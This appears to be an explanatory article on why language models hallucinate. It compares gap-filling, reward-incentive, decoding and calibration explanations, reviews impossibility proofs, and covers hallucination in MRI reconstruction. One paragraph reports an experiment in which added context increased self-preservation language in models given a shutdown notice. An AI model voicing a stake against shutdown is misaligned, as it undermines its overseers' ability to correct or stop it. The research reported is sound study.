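# Hallucination as gap-filling: do generative models invent answers wherever nothing constrains them?

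## How generative models answer, and four explanations of hallucination

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is a plausible output that is false or unsupported by the information it should be based on. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from May 2025. Researchers asked ChatGPT for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and it wrongly answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". Two other popular models gave two other wrong titles, with different universities and years.

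According to the gap-filling account of hallucination, these models were all working normally. Each produced a likely-looking continuation of the text before it, as it does when it answers correctly, but here nothing determined what the continuation had to be. The three rival explanations are rewards for guessing, the way software picks outputs from a model's probabilities, and a mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

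### From a probability distribution to an answer

A generative model learns from examples how probable different outputs are, then produces new outputs according to those probabilities. The outputs are arrangements of pixels for an image model and text for a language model. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, 2023) defines a language model as simply a probability distribution over sequences of tokens. Tokens are the words or word fragments that software splits a text into before the model processes it. For instance, one model receives the name DEEPSEEK as D/EEP/SEE/K.

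The first stage of training, pretraining, fits this distribution to a very large body of text. Write *p* for the distribution of the training text and *p̂* for the model's approximation. Training adjusts the model to make the following quantity, the cross-entropy, as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\,[-\log \hat p(x)]$$

This is an average over training texts *x*. The lower the probability the model assigned to a text, the more that text adds to the total. The formula has no term for truth. If a true sentence and a false one occur equally often in the corpus, they influence the model equally, and training favors true statements only because people write them more often and more consistently than any particular falsehood. This stage produces a base model.

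The probability of a whole text equals the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. A model can therefore write one token at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then the software selects one, appends it to the text, and repeats the cycle. Kalai and colleagues warn against overemphasizing this process, because their statistical argument applies to any model that fits the distribution of language, whatever its internal design, and because people also speak one word at a time.

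The selection step has its own name, decoding, and its own settings. As *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models Using Diversion Decoding* (2026) explains, greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Top-k decoding draws at random from the *k* most probable, and top-p (or nucleus) decoding draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to *p*. A further setting, temperature, reshapes the probabilities before the draw. With *z* for the model's raw score for each token and *τ* for the temperature, *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) gives the rule as

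$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes these to roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and raising it to 2 changes them to roughly 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Temperature does not change the order of the candidates, so if the most probable token is false, lowering the temperature makes the model choose it more often.

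After pretraining, developers turn the base model into an assistant through post-training, often by rewarding the responses they prefer. They can also teach the model abstention, which means declining to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know". An abstention is itself a string of tokens, so the model will produce it only if training has made it probable enough in the right contexts.

### What counts as a hallucination

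"Hallucination" once had a narrower meaning in language research. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026), machine translation researchers used it for translations unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers working on automatic summaries then adopted the word, and in summaries two faults need to be distinguished. The first is contradicting the source. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which an article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the summary says the regulator rejected it. The second is adding something the source doesn't mention, such as the vaccine's price, which may well be true even though the source doesn't support it.

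Once people began asking models questions without supplying a document, "hallucination" came to cover false statements about the world. The same taxonomy gives the example of the "Parisian Tiger", an animal that never existed, with an invented extinction date of 1885.

Specialists call a hallucination that contradicts the input "intrinsic" and most others "extrinsic", but the meaning of "extrinsic" has changed. In work on summaries, it means a claim that nobody can verify from the source. Kalai and colleagues use it for a claim that conflicts with the training data or external reality. Because of this ambiguity, describing the error in plain words is safer than using the label.

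Researchers also disagree on whether a hallucination has to sound confident. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited papers from five major conferences with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the first authors. Twenty-three said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work. This makes it harder to compare explanations of hallucination. Some explanations predict a change in how often models hedge, and a score that treats "I'm not sure, perhaps 2002" the same as a flat "2002" can't detect that change.

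Liu and colleagues, in a proposal first posted in December 2025, try to unify all these uses by defining hallucination as inaccurate world modeling that the user can observe. To apply the definition, an evaluator has to specify the reference world (such as a source document, a database, the real world or the position on a chessboard), the part of that world the model has access to, and a rule for which source takes precedence when sources conflict. The evaluator then splits the output into separate claims and marks each as true, false or unknown, and the output counts as a hallucination if at least one claim is false.

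In their opening example, a user supplies a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. This reply is a hallucination if the reference world is the passage, but correct if it is the real world. Much of the disagreement over benchmarks arises because people don't state which reference world they are using.

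The definition has two awkward consequences, however. First, it does not count claims that come out as "unknown". If a model invents a capital city and a population of two million for the fictional country of Freedonia, the capital counts as a hallucination but the population does not. Second, Liu and colleagues deliberately exclude what they call incentive errors, where a model may register its own uncertainty but has been trained to sound confident anyway. This exclusion settles by definition part of what the rival accounts dispute. The looser definition at the start works better for comparing causes because it leaves open why the output was false, but the requirement to name the reference world is still worth keeping.

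### Three senses of "grounded"

An answer can be grounded in the training data, in the input (the prompt and any accompanying documents), or in an external record such as a database or an official register. These sources can support different answers to the same question, such as "When was the latest Summer Olympics?", an example from the hallucination benchmark *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025).

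Asked where the latest Summer Olympics took place, a model whose training data end in September 2023 answers Tokyo, 2021. Its training data support that answer, but the external record contradicts it because Paris hosted the Games in 2024. Bang and colleagues class this as a lapse of factuality, not a hallucination. If a user supplies a document stating that the 2024 Games took place on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document, "Paris" matches the external record but contradicts the input, while only the input supports "Mars". "Cape Town" would be an invention in every sense, because the city has never hosted the Games and neither the training data nor the document supports it.

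The Tokyo answer also shows a limit of the gap-filling account. The training data did constrain the model, but to an out-of-date answer. Popular misconceptions work the same way, since thousands of web pages may constrain the model to a wrong answer. Gap-filling can explain only the falsehoods that arise where a constraint is missing, and anyone who wants to test it must say in advance which constraint that is.

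Here, a grounded domain means the range of questions whose answers one of these three sources fixes. Some grounded domains have a formal boundary, which is an explicit rule or record that marks exactly where they end. For example, a database either contains a given court case or does not, and a proof checker either accepts a proof or rejects it. Training data have no such boundary, because their coverage thins out gradually, from facts that thousands of pages repeat to facts that occur once or never.

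### Where the gap-filling idea came from

In image processing, invention was at first the goal. *Hallucinating Faces* (Baker and Kanade, 2000) describes a program for enlarging surveillance pictures of faces, the smallest 12 by 16 pixels, to 96 by 128. Each pixel of the small picture fixes only the average of the block of pixels it covers in the large one, so countless large pictures fit the same small one. To choose among them, the program learned a prior, meaning the assumptions a model has from training before it receives a particular input. This prior came from several hundred photographs of faces and captured how brightness tends to change across a face. "The additional pixels are, in effect, hallucinated," Baker and Kanade wrote. The method did better than ordinary interpolation on faces but worse on a mixed set of mostly outdoor scenes. A companion paper, *Limits on Super-Resolution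 and How to Break Them* (Baker and Kanade, 2000), showed that the constraints from the input become less useful as the magnification grows, so the result depends more on the prior.

The present use of the word may or may not come from this paper. In *Just noise in the neurons*, an essay against the metaphor, von Csefalvay (2025) tentatively traces it there, but Liu and colleagues begin their history with a 2019 translation paper. The same idea resurfaced for language models in December 2023, when Andrej Karpathy, then at OpenAI, wrote on X that "hallucination is all LLMs do" (LLMs are large language models). In the post, which the programmer Simon Willison (2023) copied to his weblog, Karpathy described the models as dream machines. He wrote that a prompt starts the dream, that the result is usually useful, and that people say "hallucination" only when it strays into factual error.

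The Decoder's *Here is an interesting take on LLM hallucinations by Andrej Karpathy* recounts that Karpathy also contrasted the language model with a search engine, which does not dream at all. He conceded that an assistant, the product that developers build around a model, does have a hallucination problem. This makes his slogan less fatalistic, because even if a base model only ever dreams, developers can still build the assistant to look things up, check them or decline to answer.

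### Four explanations and their predictions

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) defend the strongest version of the gap-filling account. A transformer, the network design behind most current language models, extends patterns of text and interpolates where those patterns are sparse. They argue that it cannot detect internally when it has done this, so rewards can change its surface behavior, such as how often it guesses and in what tone, but cannot teach it when to abstain. On their account, only an external check on truth, combined with forced abstention, will end the inventions. A milder version also treats invention as ordinary generation without a constraint, but does not claim that models lack internal signals. If a model does carry a usable signal that it doesn't know an answer, that would refute the strong version but not the milder one.

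Kalai and colleagues, who defend the incentive account, accept that pretraining produces errors for statistical reasons, but argue that the errors survive post-training because of how models are tested. Most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average, while abstaining earns zero, so developers who tune a model for high scores are in effect tuning it to guess. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, adds that the tests help hallucinations persist but do not directly cause them. If the incentive account is right, penalizing wrong answers will make a model abstain more, even without new facts or outside checks. The extra abstentions must also fall mainly on questions the model would have got wrong, because a model that declined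 every question would stop hallucinating too.

Supporters of the decoding account attribute hallucination to the step that turns probabilities into text, but they disagree about which settings cause it. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a high temperature and nucleus sampling can lead to false statements. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) includes greedy and low-temperature decoding among the causes, because an early wrong token affects every later one and a sharpened distribution strengthens the effect of any false associations the model has learned. Both versions imply that the rate of hallucination should change considerably when only the decoding settings change.

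Early evidence suggests that this account explains a modest share of hallucinations. On a hallucination test for models that answer questions about pictures, *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) reports a rate of 34% with greedy decoding, 36% with top-p and 42% with top-k. The choice of method matters, but about a third of the answers contained hallucinations even with the best of the three. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) resampled confident hallucinations from two models at various temperatures. Up to a temperature of 0.5, more than four in five of the new samples repeated the same false name. At 0.7, the share fell to about seven in ten, but the right name appeared in fewer than 7.1% of cases. Confident errors are the most likely to recur when resampled, so these figures probably overstate how often hallucinations in general persist. Kim and colleagues find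 some errors that disappear under some rewording, changed instruction or decoding setting, and others that survive every variation they tried. Because their test mixes the three kinds of change, it cannot show that decoding alone removed the errors.

On the calibration account, models hallucinate because their confidence doesn't match how often they are right. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, treat confident hallucination as one of several forms of miscalibration, but they call their framework diagnostic and do not claim that miscalibration is the sole root cause. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) goes further and hypothesizes that some post-training recipes cause hallucinations by corrupting calibration.

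The account is ambiguous because "confidence" can mean two things. If it means the probabilities that a base model assigns to texts, better calibration does not bring fewer falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala showed that a calibrated model must produce some, and *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reduced hallucination by deliberately introducing miscalibration, concentrating probability on facts the model had learned well. The account is more plausible if "confidence" means the certainty attached to a particular answer. Even then, calibration indicates how likely an answer is to be wrong but does not prevent the error. A model that attaches 30% confidence to each of ten answers and gets three right is perfectly calibrated but wrong seven times. To reduce hallucinations, it must also report its confidence or abstain when that confidence is below some threshold.

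| Account | Change the decoding rule | Change the reward | Improve the match between confidence and accuracy | Add evidence or an outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap-filling | Different inventions at much the same rate | Fewer guesses perhaps, but poorly placed abstentions (strong version) | Little effect without new constraints | Invention stops where the evidence fixes the answer and goes on beyond it |
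| Incentive | Little effect | Large fall, through well-placed abstentions | Helps once the scoring makes abstention pay | Corrects the facts supplied; guessing goes on elsewhere |
| Decoding | Large change in the rate | Little effect unless it reshapes the token probabilities | Little effect | Helps where it moves the right token into the lead |
| Calibration | Helps only if it brings confidence closer to accuracy | Helps if it rewards honest confidence, harms if it rewards bluffing | Fewer confident falsehoods | Fewer errors, but those that remain still sound sure |

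The last column hardly separates the accounts because all four predict fewer false answers when a model gets better evidence or a checker blocks its mistakes. A successful database or checker is therefore weak support for gap-filling in particular. The decoding and reward columns separate the accounts better because their predictions differ while the available evidence stays the same. The accounts also partly overlap, since Kalai and colleagues already accept that base models fill gaps for statistical reasons. They disagree with Ackermann and Emanuilov about whether training alone can teach a model to stop when a question goes beyond what it has learned.

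## The argument that hallucination is normal operation without constraint

The strong version of the gap-filling account comes from two papers. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, presented it in September of that year, drawing on the philosopher Martin Heidegger's idea that people understand things by living among them. In December they turned it against the incentive account in *Incentives or Ontology?*. Taken together, the two papers argue in five steps:

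1. A transformer must continue the text, and nothing in its design lets it withhold output.
2. It tracks associations between words, not facts. "Socrates", "Plato" and "Athens" lie close together in its internal space because they often appear together in writing.
3. Where the training data are sparse, it interpolates, filling the gap with details that fit the surrounding pattern.
4. It cannot detect that it has done so. A rare pattern and a missing fact both show up inside the model as a weak signal about what comes next.
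5. Rewards therefore change only the surface and can't teach the model when to abstain.

The conclusion that only an outside check can stop a model from inventing answers depends heavily on step 4, because a model that could detect when it was interpolating could in principle learn to stop there.

Kalai and colleagues' statistical argument doesn't depend on a model's internal design. It also holds for error-free training data and for models that reason or search. If they are right, a new architecture alone would not prevent these errors, and Ackermann and Emanuilov are wrong to blame the transformer in particular.

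Ackermann and Emanuilov predict four forms of invention at the edge of the training data. A model may make up specifics, such as the life story of an obscure person. It may assert a cause where its data contain only an association, or cite articles that look genuine but don't exist. It may also blend two superficially similar entities. All four errors are familiar, but a model rewarded for guessing during training would make them too, so the more useful prediction is that inventions should become more common as the training data become sparser.

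### Aristotle as Galileo's pupil

The September paper illustrates the argument with a prompt in which a user states that Aristotle learned important lessons about celestial motion from Galileo and asks how this influenced Aristotle's philosophy. Aristotle died nearly 1,900 years before Galileo was born, but Ackermann and Emanuilov expect a model to reply fluently that Galileo's telescope observations shaped Aristotle's view of the heavens.

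They attribute the error to the model's "flat" internal space. Aristotle, Galileo, philosophy and astronomy often occur together in writing, so a story that connects them reads well, and nothing in the space rules out Galileo teaching Aristotle, who lived before him. The same model often gives the correct dates when asked for them directly. They think this is because a question about dates leads the model to associations in which chronology matters, while a question about ideas does not.

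The example fits the premises less well than it first appears. Ackermann and Emanuilov themselves say that these topics often occur together, so the training data are not sparse here. The model is also constrained, but its constraints conflict. The prompt states the false claim as fact, the training data contradict it, and the model wrongly follows the prompt.

Ackermann and Emanuilov also concede that current frontier models are less likely to make this mistake. They credit reinforcement learning and retrieval, which they describe as scaffolding that hides the flaw without repairing it. That may be so, but researchers could test it. If training has only suppressed well-known blunders, models should still accept false premises of kinds that the training didn't cover.

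Their seven case studies with GPT-4 raise the same difficulty, because they include errors inside a grounded domain. In one, the prompt places a flashlight in a drawer and batteries on a shelf, followed by a question about where the flashlight is. The model's answer is the shelf, even though the input fixed the correct answer. In another, the model's output credits Marie Curie with discovering nuclear fission in 1950. She died in 1934, and the training data fixed the facts here, since many texts describe her life.

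The September paper also reports a small experiment on twelve models, with ten trials per condition. Adding a fictional history of reasoning to a shutdown notice increased self-preservation language in ten of the models, while a reminder that the model had no self or goals reduced it in most. This shows that context can steer a model toward a familiar kind of story, but not that the model invents facts because its data are sparse.

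### Two related versions

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, agrees that producing text from learned patterns is normal and necessary, but places the fault one step later, when a system releases such text as if evidence supported it. Hintsanen's remedy is to improve how the system decides which answers to release, which can be done without changing the generator.

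Hintsanen tried two controls on GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, using 50 questions in five groups of ten. In one group, the supplied text contained the answer. In the others, the answer was missing, two sources contradicted each other, the text was on topic but unhelpful, or the prompt demanded a confident answer to an unanswerable question. One control was an instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. The other was an automatic gate that combined three scores between 0 and 1: agreement among three sampled answers (*A*), stability when the question was reworded (*P*), and the share of the answer's content words that appeared in the supplied text (*C*). The gate blocked an answer if its support deficit exceeded 0.55:

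$$S = 1 - \frac{A + P + C}{3}$$

With neither control, the models hallucinated on 30% to 50% of the questions. The instruction alone reduced this to zero for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and to 6% for GPT-3.5-turbo, but the two GPT-4o models each abstained needlessly on one of the ten answerable questions. With the gate alone, the rate was 18% to 24%, and the gate failed mostly where sources conflicted. A model that picks one of the conflicting sources gives the same answer each time, in words taken from the text. In these failures, *A* was at least 0.67, *P* at least 0.46 and *C* at least 0.26, so the deficit was at most 0.54 and the answer passed the gate. Hintsanen concludes that a system needs both controls, but for the two GPT-4o models the combination did no better than the instruction alone.

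The test was small and artificial, and all three models are now old, but the result is still a problem for the strong version of the argument. The instruction supplied no missing facts, yet the models abstained almost entirely where the text didn't settle the question. Ackermann and Emanuilov argue that abstention is only "a learned linguistic pattern" that appears in contexts resembling earlier abstentions. But a learned pattern that appears in nearly all the right places still keeps models from inventing answers there. The test can't establish whether a model can place abstentions equally well when the gap is in its training data rather than in the supplied text. Hintsanen's second test, 100 questions with no supplied text, doesn't settle this either, because it counted every answer as a hallucination, including any that were true.

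In *Ungrounded Divergence*, Armendariz (2025), a Texas lawyer, makes a more philosophical version of the argument. He starts from the philosopher Saul Kripke's puzzle about "quus", an operation that gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 110 and otherwise gives 5. A learner that has seen only examples with numbers below 110 can't tell which rule produced them, so it might answer 120 + 10 with either 130 or 5. Armendariz argues that language models are in the same position. They learn a function from finite examples, and on an unfamiliar input that function may diverge from the truth without any internal error signal. He calls the result "ungrounded divergence" and says three features together guarantee it: finite training data, no access to truth during generation, and random selection of outputs.

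The puzzle doesn't show that errors are guaranteed, however. It shows that finite examples don't force a learner to adopt the right rule, but a learner may still adopt it, as people do when they learn addition from a finite number of sums. Random selection isn't essential to hallucination, since models still hallucinate under greedy decoding. Armendariz would need a further argument to show that errors must occur, and several mathematicians and computer scientists have tried to supply one.

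### What the proofs of inevitability assume

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, adapt a method that Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They treat a language model as a computable function, meaning a program that returns an output for every input. Imagine a table that lists a family of models down the side, including every stage of their training, and all possible questions along the top. Now construct a "truth" that reverses each answer on the diagonal:

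| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 1 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Constructed truth | no | yes | no |

Model 0 is wrong about question 0, model 1 about question 1, and so on. If the true answer to each question n instead differs from the answers of models 0 through n, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions. When answers are open-ended, there is always another string that can be the true answer. A further theorem covers any single computable model.

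The proof is valid, but its assumptions favor the conclusion. It assumes that each question has exactly one correct answer and that the models learn only from pairs of questions and answers. Most importantly, it allows the truth to be defined as whatever contradicts the models. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, restate the proof and point out that it needs a truth defined outside the set of models. It therefore shows that for every model there is some possible world in which the model errs. To extend the result to the actual world, Xu and colleagues argue that their formal world is part of the real one, but real facts such as birthdays and court records were not chosen to contradict a language model. They also concede that the theorem for single models does not apply to a model with access to external knowledge.

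Mohsin and colleagues give another proof that doesn't rely on a contrived truth. It uses the undecidability of the halting problem, which means that no program can determine, for every computer program, whether that program will eventually stop. They show that a model forced to answer yes or no to this question must be wrong infinitely often. If it made only finitely many errors, a lookup table could correct them, and the model and table together would solve the halting problem.

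Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, asks what remains of this limit if a system may abstain. A system that always abstains makes no errors, so the question becomes how much a system can answer while staying correct. A given set of axioms proves some statements of arithmetic, refutes others, and leaves the rest undecided. A program that searches through all possible proofs will eventually classify every provable or refutable statement, but it will search forever on the undecided ones. Imamura shows that no program that always finishes can answer yes to every provable statement and no to every refutable one, even if any response to the undecided ones is allowed. A program that always finishes and makes no errors must therefore sometimes abstain on a statement that the axioms prove or refute.

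This limit disappears in simpler domains, such as arithmetic with only addition, where an algorithm can settle every question. Imamura also stresses that the theorem concerns worst cases and doesn't estimate how often real systems hallucinate. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) gives a similar warning about a theorem by Bastounis and colleagues. They proved that a system that always answers, and stays correct when someone rewords a question, must hallucinate infinitely often on certain problems, some in basic arithmetic. A system with an "I don't know" function can avoid this, but current models lack the consistency that the theorem assumes.

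Errors can be infinite in number and still extremely rare. Suppose a machine picks the number 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. There are infinitely many numbers above 20, but the machine picks one of them less than once in a million tries on average. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to the diagonal proof in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They show that with enough good data, a suitable algorithm can push the probability of hallucination as close to zero as anyone wants, even though it still gets infinitely many questions wrong.

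Their assumptions are also demanding. Every training answer must be correct, the training questions must come from the same distribution as the later ones, and the amount of data may have to be enormous. The algorithm in their proof is a memorizer that stores the answers it has seen and returns a blank for everything else. Suzuki and colleagues use it only to show that diagonal proofs can't explain the errors people meet in practice, and they don't recommend building it. The memorizer offers some indirect support for the milder gap-filling account, because it makes errors rarer simply by leaving fewer gaps.

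Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, rejects the assumption that later questions resemble the training questions. In what he calls a closed world, past regularities continue to hold, and more data can reduce errors to a low level. In an open world, the tasks have no fixed limit and the future may differ from the past. He cites Bertrand Russell's turkey, which is fed every day and concludes that food will always come, but is then slaughtered.

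Xu therefore separates errors of memory from errors of generalization. Developers can in principle correct a model that contradicts a fact in its training data, but no finite amount of past data can rule out that a pattern will fail when the model extends it to a new case. Adding a second model to check the first doesn't solve the problem, because the checker also has to generalize. This argument is closer to ordinary experience than the diagonal proof, but it shows only that nothing guarantees a generalization will be correct, which is a weaker claim than "inevitable" suggests. How often generalizations fail is an empirical question, and the argument applies to people as much as to machines.

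### Avoiding false answers without losing true ones

A model that only ever produces the sentence "I am a language model" never hallucinates, as Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) observe in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, but it is useless. They study whether a model can avoid invalid output and still be able to produce everything valid.

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) provides the formal setting. A learner sees examples from an unknown set of valid strings, which is one of a known list of candidate sets, and must produce new strings from the same set. Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed that a learner can always reach a point after which all its output is valid, even if it never identifies the true set. However, their method achieves this by narrowing its range of possible outputs as it goes.

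Kalavasis and colleagues proved that some such loss is unavoidable for most collections of candidates. A large class of models, including those that predict the next token, can't both stay valid and cover every valid string. But Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, found a method that limits the loss, so that its valid output makes up a positive share of the true set. Multiples of ten, for example, make up a tenth of the whole numbers, while powers of ten make up a vanishing share. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) leaves open when a learner can cover more of the set by accepting more errors, and *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (November 2026) still treats the extent of possible coverage as a central question.

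One result in this work challenges the claim that rewards change only the surface. The conflict between validity and full coverage disappears for any countable list of candidates if the learner also receives negative examples, meaning strings labeled as invalid. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that feedback during post-training could supply such examples. This feedback carries information about where the valid set ends, so it does more than alter a model's tone. The theorem lets the number of examples grow without limit, so it doesn't show that a realistic amount of feedback is enough, but it undermines the idea that feedback can't help in principle.

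### Where the premises are weak

A model must always produce a continuation, but this does little to explain why it would invent an answer, because "I don't know" is also a continuation. Ackermann and Emanuilov reply that abstention is only a learned pattern, but on their account the model also produces correct answers by extending patterns. They don't conclude from this that it can't learn to answer correctly, so the same fact about abstention doesn't by itself show that it can't learn to abstain correctly.

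Interpolation is not always a mistake either. Xu notes that training data can't list every sum, such as 14159 + 26535 = 40694, but a model that has learned how addition works can still answer ones it hasn't seen. He adds that nobody wants a system that responds "I don't know" to every question outside its records. Whether a fact is in the training data therefore matters less than whether something else determines the answer. No rule determines an obscure person's date of birth, for example, whereas a model can work out an unseen sum from the rules of arithmetic.

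Ackermann and Emanuilov anticipate the objection that models are often right. They reply that text contains traces of time, cause and social life, so a model can reproduce correct answers when a prompt activates those traces, though the same kind of prompt may produce an error on another occasion. In their view, the same mechanism produces both correct answers and errors. This claim is plausible and central to every version of the gap-filling account. But a shared mechanism can't explain why one answer is true and another false, so something else must differ between the two cases.

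The claim that a model can't detect its own interpolation is weakened by the fact that a model doesn't need a concept of ignorance to abstain in the right places, only a signal that tends to accompany error. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that sparse regions produce a weaker signal, but they object that this is only a statistical fact, with no such concept behind it. Armendariz grants that low token probabilities are a partial warning of error, but notes that a model can also assign high probability to a falsehood. Experiments on the models themselves are needed to establish how reliable such signals are and how rewards affect abstention.

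### When "ungrounded" just means "wrong"

The most serious objection to this account is that it may be true by definition. If the ungrounded domain is defined as the questions a model gets wrong, then every error occurs there, and no observation could count against the account.

Some of the definitions come close to this. Ackermann and Emanuilov describe the boundary as the region where textual patterns "fail to correspond to actual facts" or where the training data provide too little grounding. Only the second criterion can be tested, because the first just restates that the output is false. They also include prompts that require finer distinctions than the model's associations can make. This would cover Aristotle and Galileo, but nobody could tell that until the model had failed. Armendariz says divergence occurs where the learned function lacks "any grounding", but he offers no way to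 identify that region before an error appears.

Mathematical definitions can have the same effect. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in Kalai and Vempala's framework, a fact is whatever belongs to the distribution of documents the model learns from. For a model trained on Wikipedia, any statement absent from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, even if it is true. This convention is reasonable for proving theorems, but it makes "hallucinations lie outside the data" true by definition.

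*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025) defines hallucination independently of the model's performance. For a person in a given situation, an output is a hallucination if an ideally informed human could not conclude it from reliable content. A lucky guess therefore counts as a hallucination even when it is true, and an error repeated from a reliable source does not. The definition is hard to apply because nobody can list everything an ideally informed human could conclude.

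Simpler measures can serve the same purpose for particular tasks. Before running the model, researchers can count how often a fact appears in the training data, check whether a supplied passage contains the answer, or look up a case in a register. If errors are as common for facts that appear thousands of times in the data as for facts that never appear, the gap-filling account fails for that task. If a general rule determines the answer, as in addition, researchers also have to record that in advance, or each correct answer to an unseen question will look like a counterexample.

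Ackermann and Emanuilov call their September predictions falsifiable and recommend testing base models without retrieval or reinforcement learning. But their categories, which include temporality, mood and the practical use of objects, are too loose for such a test. They put the false claim about Marie Curie under "disclosure", though its impossible date would fit equally well under "temporality". A fair test would have to assign each prompt to a category, and predict the model's error rate on it, before anyone saw the answers.

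## Image reconstruction and image generation

In medical imaging, researchers can locate the gaps before they look at any errors, because the physics of the scanner determines which parts of an image the data constrain. This avoids the circularity that weakens many versions of the gap-filling account.

### The part of an image that a scanner can't measure

A scanner records measurements, and software works backward from them to an image. Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, start from the standard linear model of this process:

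$$g = Hf + n$$

Here *f* is the true image, written as a list of pixel values, *H* is a matrix that describes the scanner, *n* is noise and *g* is the recorded data. A fast scan takes fewer measurements than the image has pixels, so many different images produce the same data. They differ from one another only by patterns in the null space of *H*, which are the patterns that *H* turns into zero. Any image splits into a part that the scanner measures and a part in the null space:

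$$f = H^{+}Hf + (I - H^{+}H)f$$

The pseudoinverse *H*⁺ recovers the part of the image that the data determine and sets the rest to zero. *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves an image unchanged. Filling in the null part requires a prior. Engineers can write one by hand, such as a preference for smooth areas, or train a neural network on other scans to learn one.

Suppose an image has two pixels and the scanner measures only their sum, which is 10. According to the prior, the left pixel usually exceeds the right by 4, so the software returns (7, 3), but the true image is (9, 1).

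| | Image | Measured part | Null part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | (9, 1) | (5, 5) | (4, −4) |
| Reconstruction | (7, 3) | (5, 5) | (2, −2) |
| Error | (−2, 2) | (0, 0) | (−2, 2) |

The reconstruction fits the data perfectly, and its whole error lies in the null part, so comparing the reconstruction with the data cannot reveal it. The prior still helped, because without one the pseudoinverse would give (5, 5), which is further from the truth than (7, 3).

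Bhadra and colleagues used this split to define hallucination maps. Their null-space map subtracts the true null part from the reconstructed one, so it shows only errors that come from the prior. In the example it would be (−2, 2). A second map, which can be computed from the data alone, shows where the measured part of a reconstruction differs from what the data support. Computing the null-space map requires the true image, which hospitals don't have, so researchers can use it to compare reconstruction methods in a laboratory but not to check a patient's scan. They still use it this way, and *CHEM* (2025) includes it as a comparison for a newer method of detecting hallucinations.

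Bhadra and colleagues tried the maps on simulated MRI scans that kept a third of the usual data. They trained a neural network on 2,500 brain images of adults and compared it with two methods that learn nothing from other scans. One has a built-in preference for smooth areas, and the other uses the structure of an untrained network as its prior. The test set had 69 images of adults and 69 of children from an epilepsy surgery dataset. In the regions that the null-space maps marked, the median similarity to the true image (1 means identical) was as follows:

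| Method | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on adults | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Preference for smooth areas | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Untrained network | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The simulated scanner, and therefore the null space, was the same for both groups. The trained network no longer outperformed the other methods on the children's images because its prior suited them less well. Those images also came from different machines, so the study can't separate the effect of age from that of equipment. One false structure came from noise in the measurements, so it wasn't a hallucination in this sense. It appeared in the output of all three methods, and the null-space map correctly left it out.

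These errors can add or remove details. In *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, Buğday et al. (2026) show a brain image with an extra sulcus (a groove in the brain's surface) and another image from which the software erased signs of a torn meniscus. *HalluGen* (2025) separates errors that contradict the measurements from errors that fit them but are still wrong, like the one in the two-pixel example. *Hallucinations in medical devices* (2025) describes the null-space shuttle, a technique that prevents contradictions by stopping a network from altering the measured data. The technique also blocks useful changes, such as removing noise, and it can't ensure that the null part is correct.

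### Limits that hold for every reconstruction method

Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, prove that some invention is inevitable when more than one realistic image fits the data. They call a method consistent if running its output through the scanner model reproduces the data to within the noise. A consistent method can hallucinate only details that change the data by at most twice the noise level, so the scanner barely registers them. They also prove that if a consistent method returns one image, or a tight cluster of images, then for some possible true image it will hallucinate details of any size up to half the distance between the two most different realistic images that fit the same data.

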